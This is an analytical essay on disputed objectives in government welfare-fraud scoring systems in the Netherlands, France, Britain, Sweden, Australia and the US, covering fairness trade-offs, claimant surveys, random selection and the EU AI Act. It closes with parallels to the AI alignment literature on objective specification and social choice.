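*Rechtvaardige algoritmes* (2023), a study by CPB, the Dutch government's economic research institute, examined how to make selection algorithms fairer. According to Computable, the study found that leaving information out does not always have the desired effect. Developers can get a representative selection by specifying each group's share of it, but the researchers said that there is no objectively correct answer and that people have to agree on one. Developers who remove every proxy they can find therefore still have to decide what result they want.

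Poor management is the explanation that applies most widely. Rotterdam's auditors could not trace who had made the ethical choices, Dutch tax officials deleted records, and Australian officials misled the Ombudsman. *The Digital Welfare State* (Kersing, 2026), a qualitative study of Rotterdam's welfare system, examines how working with data changes the responsibilities of local politicians and the work of frontline staff. Better management would have exposed several of these failures earlier and might have prevented Robodebt.

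Amsterdam is the best counterexample. The city consulted claimants, tested for bias, hired outside reviewers and stopped when the results were bad. Its managers made mistakes, such as using a threshold that was probably too low. But the Participation Council had objected before anyone saw a test result, and even a flawless pilot would not have resolved its objection.

Technical expertise has a similar limit. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), an Eindhoven University of Technology study, examined whether fairness measures can detect and prevent discrimination. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the study concluded that the measures resemble the legal tests in some respects but cannot prove or remedy discrimination on their own.

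### What perfect predictions would leave

Better data could have prevented many of the wrongs. Payslips would have shown that many people pursued under Robodebt owed nothing. Random checks would have given Rotterdam less distorted data about its recipients, and fuller birth records would help the IRS recognise Black fathers' valid claims. A model that never made a mistake would flag no honest person, which would remove the main complaint of women in Sweden and of older people applying for benefit advances in Britain.

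The French figures show what would remain. About 31% of single parents' files and 15.5% of other files contain an overpayment that meets CNAF's target. Suppose a perfect model identified all of these households:

- Single parents are 16% of claimants, so those with an overpayment make up 0.16 × 31% = 5.0% of all households.
- Other households with an overpayment make up 0.84 × 15.5% = 13.0%.
- Single parents are therefore 5.0 / 18.0, or about 28%, of the households the model identifies.

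This is well below their 43% share of the highest scores today, but well above their 16% share of claimants. CNAF would also have a list of about 2.5 million households. At the 2024 rate of 166,000 score-based checks a year, it could check only one in 15 of them annually. It could choose at random, start with the largest sums or start with the households best able to repay, and each method would put the burden on different people. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) similarly argues that scarcity amplifies relative inequality when algorithms allocate resources, using child welfare in Toronto as one example.

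In the United States, the IRS would still have to choose between auditing the returns with the largest credit errors and those with the largest total underpayments, and the racial gap would still depend on that choice.

A more accurate model could even have made the Dutch childcare scandal worse, because finding every family with €200 unpaid would have exposed more parents to demands for €10,000.

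Perfect accuracy would have made some disputes milder. If only about 3% of Amsterdam's applicants had done something wrong, a perfect model would have sent only those people to an investigator, and the Participation Council's complaint about proportionality would have been much weaker. But the city would still have scored everyone else. SyRI's critics could also have objected to linking so many private records even if every risk report had been correct.

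### The problem of learning from known failures

The strongest objection to drawing general conclusions from these systems is that they became well known largely because something had gone wrong or somebody suspected that it had. Suppose governments run 100 scoring systems, all with disputed objectives, and ten fail because of bad data. Someone who studies only those ten will find a disputed objective each time and may blame it for the failure, although the 90 successful systems had disputed objectives too.

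The objection defeats any claim about how often such systems fail, or whether a disputed objective makes failure more likely. It matters less for comparisons within a single case. The American researchers kept the returns and the kind of model the same and changed the target, so their result doesn't depend on how the IRS came to their attention. The French calculation likewise doesn't depend on how that case came to attention. Both show that the choice of objective can change who bears the burden, but not how often that choice causes a system to fail.

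Officials can be biased too, which adds to the difficulty. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was testing a model, so some of the criticism in these cases compares a model whose bias was measured with officials whose bias was not. Comparison with random selection is harder for agencies to dismiss, because random selection gives everyone the same chance of being checked. It usually finds fewer errors, though, and whether to accept that loss is another dispute about the objective.

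Secrecy also affects which cases come to light. Lighthouse Reports sent information requests in nine countries and found the Swedish agency by far the least open. As an experiment, the journalists asked it for figures it had already published in its annual reports, and it refused, calling them confidential. Official registers are incomplete too. The Staatscommissie cites a 2025 study by the foundation Algorithm Audit, which found that Dutch public bodies had classed only 13 of their 370 algorithms as high-risk, a classification the foundation criticised. The Staatscommissie also observes that public debate about profiling tends to start after an incident and focus on that particular abuse.

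An audit of systems in ordinary use gives a somewhat better sample. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), by the Netherlands' national Court of Audit, tested nine government algorithms and found that three met its requirements and six did not. Even if the auditors had drawn the nine at random, the true pass rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 70%. An algorithm can also fail such an audit for weak controls without having treated anyone unfairly.

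### Reports of success

Agencies do report that their tools work. In June 2026 the Dutch interior ministry responded to a study of automated risk selection that public service agencies had commissioned. Its letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, calls the tools essential for organisations that handle very large numbers of files. The agencies said an employee always examines a selected file before anyone makes a decision with legal effects.

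The ministry acknowledges that the study was too limited to describe public services as a whole, and that the agencies had taken only first steps in testing for bias. The letter contains no figures for errors found or people wrongly selected. The interviewees said that agencies do not keep or share the results of risk selection. Outsiders have reason to want evidence, because the government once gave parliament incorrect information about where the childcare benefits score had gone.

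Algorithm Audit called the student grants profile "effective and simple", although the data protection authority found that DUO had never evaluated it. Both may be right if Algorithm Audit tested something that DUO had not. But Algorithm Audit's later work showed that a profile can find many students who break the rules and still discriminate.

DWP points to a fall in benefit fraud. In its October 2026 answer to UK Parliament, it put the rate at 2.2%, down from a peak of 3.0% in the financial year ending 2022. It also listed several measures, including up to 3,000 extra staff, more reviews of existing claims and new legal powers. The fall is therefore weak evidence about any particular model, especially one used for advances, which make up a very small part of benefit spending.

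The better evidence of success is that DWP's advances model and Rotterdam's model both found more problems than random checks did, by the agencies' own figures. Whether this counts as success depends on what the checks are for. The Staatscommissie argues that agencies focus on finding violations and neglect the wider aim of getting people to follow the rules. In theory, profiling could even reduce compliance, because people outside the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks.

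An invented example shows how. Two groups of 10,000 people have error rates of 10% and 5%, and an agency carries out 1,000 checks.

| | Checks spread equally | All checks on the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, first group | 10% | 9% |
| Error rate, second group | 5% | 7% |
| Errors found | 75 | 90 |
| Errors in total | 1,500 | 1,600 |

The agency finds 20% more errors while the total number of errors grows. None of the agencies in the ten cases has published a test of whether this happens. Until one does, the argument is a reason to measure compliance but does not prove that profiling fails.

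Recent work across countries mostly compares legal arguments and outcomes. Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) announces a report that calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration. Amnesty describes the practice as identifying potential offenders before any offence. That description fits some policing tools better than CNAF's model, which looks for overpayments a household has already received. Both kinds of tool, however, assess people partly by their resemblance to others.

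*Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies 30 disputes over government benefits by how much access the challengers had and whether they achieved a result. It records full access and a result for both Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal, but no access and no result so far for a Serbian benefits system. The list includes only disputes, so it has the same selection problem as the ten cases.

Comparing the models' error rates across countries would be difficult because the agencies have not released Rotterdam's labels, Sweden's model or France's false positive rates by group.

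## Methods for setting an objective that people dispute

Most of the objections in these cases came from councils, campaigners and lawyers, and ordinary claimants may not share them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online surveys that asked claimants directly. The surveys covered 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

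### What claimants want, and what others think they want

The first survey asked 987 Americans, about a fifth of whom received welfare benefits, to imagine an application for benefits. A public servant would decide it in eight weeks, while an AI program would take one to six weeks less but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applications. For each of 36 combinations of time saved and added wrongful rejections, people marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Roughly half answered for themselves. The rest answered as they thought the other group would, with recipients answering as non-recipients and non-recipients as recipients.

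In the second survey, the researchers asked 1,462 people in Britain, nearly half of them claimants, similar questions about Universal Credit. This time they paid participants three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average.

| Points on the 100-point scale | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide | 5.9 | 5.7 |
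| Non-claimants' guess about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guess about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (could be chance) |

In the American survey, both groups mostly assumed that the other thought as they did. In Britain, claimants allowed for most of the difference between the groups' views, while non-claimants allowed for only about a quarter of it. Having claimed benefits before, or knowing someone who did, had no measurable effect on how accurately non-claimants guessed.

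In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Halving the waiting time made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points more likely. Claimants also gave slightly less weight to large increases in wrongful rejections, so a greater fear of mistakes does not fully explain their reluctance about AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other concerns that non-claimants fail to recognise.

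The six-point gap is small, and many people in the two groups will have agreed. The questions were also about AI that decides claims, not models that choose whom to investigate. But the surveys show why an average is a poor guide to what claimants want. If a fifth of the population claims benefits, the American average is about 1 point from the non-claimants' view and almost 5 points from the claimants'.

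A right of appeal did not close the gap. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's public summary of the study, reports that this right slightly increased trust in AI, but in the study it had no statistically significant effect on people's preferences.

### Letting a legislature or court decide

A legislature has the best claim to settle a dispute between taxpayers and claimants over a fraud algorithm's objective. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues that how much disparity to accept is a question for democratic politics. He writes that scholars can supply a fairness definition to support almost any answer, but that the public will resist an answer it finds unacceptable.

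Narayanan also explains why legislators would find the question hard. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank values such as speed and accuracy in the abstract, and that they discover what they prefer by comparing particular policies. But developers must set a machine-learning model's goal before anyone has seen the results.

Legislators could get around this by comparing finished models. In the American tax study, for example, one model selected Black claimants for audit more often, while the other led to far more money being found but selected non-Black claimants more often. A committee can debate those two results much more easily than a permitted ratio of false positive rates. However, somebody has to build and test every alternative, which France's CNAF considered too much work for even one other target.

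A vote also does not resolve the losing side's objection, and claimants are usually a minority. Courts can protect a minority, but they mostly rule on the system being challenged. The Hague court struck down the law on SyRI without deciding what kind of fraud detection would have been acceptable.

Even after a finding of discrimination, people can disagree about who was wronged. The Dutch government accepted that its checks on student grants had discriminated indirectly, and the agency responsible, DUO, is reversing all the financial measures it took under the old method between 2012 and June 2023 (DUO, *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026*, 2026). The government also planned to pay €2,000 in damages to students who had received a fine. In April 2026 a member of parliament objected that only people whom DUO had wrongly marked as fraudsters should get damages (Boomsma, *Motie van het lid Boomsma*,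 2026). Students who broke the rules have a claim if the wrong was the unequal selection, but not if it was the false accusation.

### Asking claimants, or giving them a veto

Non-claimants guess claimants' views badly even when paid for accuracy, so an agency that wants to know what claimants think has to ask them. Dong and colleagues recommend involving potential claimants in the design. This takes time, and a small panel may not represent the people a model will affect. The agency can also ignore the advice, as Amsterdam did when its claimants' council told it to stop.

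A veto would have given that advice force, but it would also have favoured the existing system. If the council had blocked Smart Check, caseworkers would have gone on wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often than others. To avoid this, the council would also have needed a say over the existing process.

Somebody must also decide who gets the veto. Honest claimants, overpaid claimants and taxpayers all have something at stake, and a group that could block every check might protect people who are cheating. A veto over a particular intrusion, such as unannounced home visits, is easier to defend than a veto over checking claims at all.

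### Publishing several measures and setting limits

Publishing results under several fairness measures is comparatively easy if an agency already has random checks and data on sex or origin. It would have revealed the disparities that the Swedish agency's own test missed. But officials and honest claimants can then each cite the measure that supports their position.

Narayanan warns that companies selling hiring software advertise that it has passed a bias audit but have not let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. An agency should therefore also publish how much better its model does than random selection.

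A limit on disparity goes further by restricting what the model may do. The agency finds as many errors as it can without exceeding a set gap between groups. Suppose it can make 1,000 checks among two groups of equal size. Checks find an error 40% of the time in group A and 30% of the time in group B, however many the agency makes in each group. The limit applies to the ratio of people wrongly checked in A to people wrongly checked in B.

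| Limit | Checks in A | Checks in B | Errors found | Wrongly checked in A | Wrongly checked in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| 2 to 1 | 700 | 300 | 370 | 420 | 210 |
| 1.25 to 1 | 593 | 407 | 359 | 356 | 285 |
| Equal | 538 | 462 | 354 | 323 | 323 |

Under the strictest limit here, the agency finds 46 fewer errors, a drop of about 12%. Another 46 people also go through a pointless check, though the burden no longer falls on one group. In practice the loss can be far larger. When researchers required equal detection at every income level in their simulation of American tax audits, the money found fell by more than three quarters.

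Politicians could choose a row from such a table, but they would first have to agree on the groups and the measure. They would also have to decide what happens when a model breaks the limit. DWP kept using its model after finding disparities it called "notable".

Narayanan objects to using fairness measures as limits at all. He regards them as warning signs that a whole decision process may discriminate, because outcomes also depend on the officials who use the scores. He cites Kentucky, where risk scores for defendants helped white people more than Black people because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges elsewhere. This is a good argument for applying a fairness limit to the checks officials carry out, not only to the scores. CNAF's ethics working group similarly asked for figures on actual checks, since inspectors may not use the new model as they used the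 old one.

Some limits on checks don't require choosing any groups. CNAF planned that, from March 2026, it would wait at least 24 months between checks on the same household, up from 12 or 18. This limits how often any family can be checked, but doesn't affect which families CNAF checks first.

### Selecting at random

The Dutch education ministry began selecting student grant recipients for fraud checks at random after it stopped using the old profile, according to a letter in the records of the Dutch House of Representatives. CNAF, the French family benefits agency, objects that random selection means giving up targeting altogether, though its working group thought the debate would be hard to avoid. According to the minutes, the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to abandon targeting models.

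Without a model, checks find fewer errors. In Rotterdam the difference was about 105 errors per 1,000 checks, according to the city's own evaluation.

Random selection doesn't satisfy every measure of fairness either. Suppose 20% of claims in one group and 10% in another contain an error, and an agency checks a random 5% of each group. People with correct claims face the same 5% risk of a check in both groups. But 80% of the checks in the first group find nothing, compared with 90% in the second, so random selection fails predictive parity. It also doesn't prevent mistakes during the check itself. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then education minister, told the Tweede Kamer that students might still win appeals after random checks.

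Combining model-selected and random checks misses fewer problems than choosing every check at random. If Rotterdam had chosen 800 of every 1,000 checks with the model and 200 at random, it would have found only about 21 fewer problems than with the model alone. The random checks would also have improved its training data and fairness tests. People in heavily flagged groups would still have faced more checks than others, so the mixture would have reduced their grievance but not removed it.

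### Preventing the errors

Agencies can make some of these choices less important by preventing overpayments, as France's prefilled income declarations and Swedish employers' absence reports are meant to do.

Prevention requires agencies to share more personal data, which the claimants in the SyRI case objected to. It also creates a new kind of error when a prefilled figure is wrong, and in France correcting such figures can raise a household's risk score.

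Preventing errors does not necessarily reduce the number of investigations. CNAF's working group expected that prefilled declarations would make many checks obsolete and that local funds would move the freed staff to score-based checks and serious fraud. If the government wants prevention to reduce the burden on claimants, it has to make that a separate decision.

### Not predicting at all

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) challenges the practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and then making a decision about them based on that prediction. Its seven objections include targets that do not match what officials care about, training data that differ from the people a model will score, and the difficulty of letting people contest a decision. The paper examines eight prominent systems and finds at least partial evidence for every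 objection in each. It concludes that developers should have to show that such a system is justified, rather than critics having to prove that it causes harm.

"Against Predictive Optimization" criticizes decisions based on predictions of individuals' futures, and most fraud scores fall partly outside that definition. An overpayment has usually happened already, so the model estimates a present fact that an inspector can check. The paper's objection that nobody can reliably foresee how a person's life will turn out therefore has less force here. Amsterdam's model learned from officials' past judgments, which the paper classes separately as automating judgment. Two of the paper's other objections still apply, because Rotterdam's target did not match its purpose and Amsterdam trained its model on a different population from the one it scored.

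In their online summary, Wang and colleagues blame the Dutch childcare scandal on an algorithm that they say wrongly accused 30,000 parents. This gives the model too much of the blame, because even without its predictions, the all-or-nothing recovery rule and officials' own investigations would have remained.

Proposed replacements include a partial lottery, which draws at random among people who meet a basic standard, and priority by simple categories, such as the age bands and occupations that American states used to distribute scarce COVID-19 vaccines. People could understand and argue about those categories, and states could use them to honour considerations that a forecast of deaths would leave out, such as gratitude to health workers.

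Simple categories make an objective easier to debate, but they don't make it fair. DUO selected students using three criteria written by people, without machine learning, and still discriminated. Publishing the criteria would have let people spot the problem sooner, but dishonest students could also have used them to work out which address to avoid.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. One high-risk category covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) place a system that flags benefit applications for fraud investigation in this category, even if a human case handler then takes over, because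 a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. That reasoning contradicts the Swedish agency's claim that selection disadvantages nobody. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026).

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, examine the data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. An agency that uses such a system must monitor it and assign trained staff to oversee it. A public body must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

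None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If CNAF's logistic regression counts as AI under the Act, the fund could use the model it introduced in January 2026 for more than four and a half years before the duties apply, unless it changes the design significantly.

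The Act also does not cover some of the kinds of system that did harm. Under recital 12, it should not apply to software that only carries out rules written by people. That would probably exclude DUO's three criteria and, in an EU country, a scheme like Robodebt.

The European Union's 2026 amendments allow organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Developers of these systems already had this permission, and the same safeguards apply. The change would make it easier for an agency in Rotterdam's position to test for the links with origin that worried the city.

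But an agency that must look for bias, and is allowed to measure it, still has to decide which fairness measure to use and how large a gap to tolerate. It could document a model designed to find only overpayments as thoroughly as one designed to find underpayments too. The Commission describes the safeguards as ensuring that systems "work as intended", but the authority decides what is intended. Amsterdam had already done much of what the Act will require, but that did not resolve the objections of its claimants' council.

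### The same problem in AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have studied a more general form of this dispute. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares the objective a designer gives an AI system to a contract. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every situation or write down everything they expect of each other. Courts, customs and shared understandings fill the gaps, but an AI system that follows only its written objective cannot draw on them.

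Rotterdam's definition of a positive case had this kind of gap because, as written, it included claimants who had been underpaid. A caseworker would have understood that these people had not broken the rules, but the model's labels did not distinguish them from people who had.

The comparison with contracts works less well when people disagree about the objective. A judge can ask what the parties to a contract probably meant, but CNAF and the single parents it checks never had a shared intention, and claimants didn't negotiate the terms.

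In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to establish which morality is true. One procedure he considers is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. In the case of benefits, people would choose how claims are checked without knowing whether they would be a taxpayer, an honest claimant in a heavily flagged group, or someone who had been overpaid.

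In the surveys, non-claimants misjudged claimants' preferences even when accuracy earned them money, so people who imagine themselves behind the veil may import their own views. Predicting what another group wants differs from choosing for oneself under uncertainty, but both require imagining a life one doesn't lead. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) place more weight on process, arguing in *A matter of principle?* that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes and that developers can justify to the people affected. Amsterdam attempted such a process in its consultation, which ended without agreement.

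Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, shows why voting can fail to settle a disputed objective. Suppose three people rank three ways of selecting claims. One of them, a privacy advocate, puts equal shares last because measuring them requires data on people's origin.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Most money found | Equal shares wrongly flagged | Random selection |
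| Claimant in a heavily flagged group | Equal shares wrongly flagged | Random selection | Most money found |
| Privacy advocate | Random selection | Most money found | Equal shares wrongly flagged |

Two of the three voters prefer finding the most money to equal shares, two prefer equal shares to random selection, and two prefer random selection to finding the most money. Whichever method they adopt, a majority would prefer another, and the winner depends on the order of the votes.

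*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) recommends that AI developers use social choice theory to decide whose opinions to collect and how to combine them. The method of combining them can matter a good deal. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that standard ways of training a language model on people's comparisons of its answers can, in the worst case, leave users much less satisfied on average than the best available model would.

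*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes models that try to avoid choosing a single view by presenting several reasonable answers, adapting to a particular user's values or reproducing the spread of opinion in a population. A chatbot can do this because it can give two users different answers. A benefits agency can make only a limited number of checks, and a check it spares one household goes to another. It can't give the official and the honest claimant each the selection rule they prefer.

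In other respects the agency's problem is easier than that of a general-purpose AI developer. A fraud score does one thing, so its makers can list the target, the threshold and the groups to compare, and random checks can reveal many of the mistakes. A general-purpose AI system acts in situations its developers never listed, for users in many countries with different laws.

A public authority is also accountable for the fraud score. Parliament can change the score's legal basis, a court can order the agency to stop using it, and voters can remove a minister. No single legislature or electorate represents everyone affected by a widely used AI model. Public accountability still depends on how much people know, since Swedish parents could not complain about a score they did not know existed.
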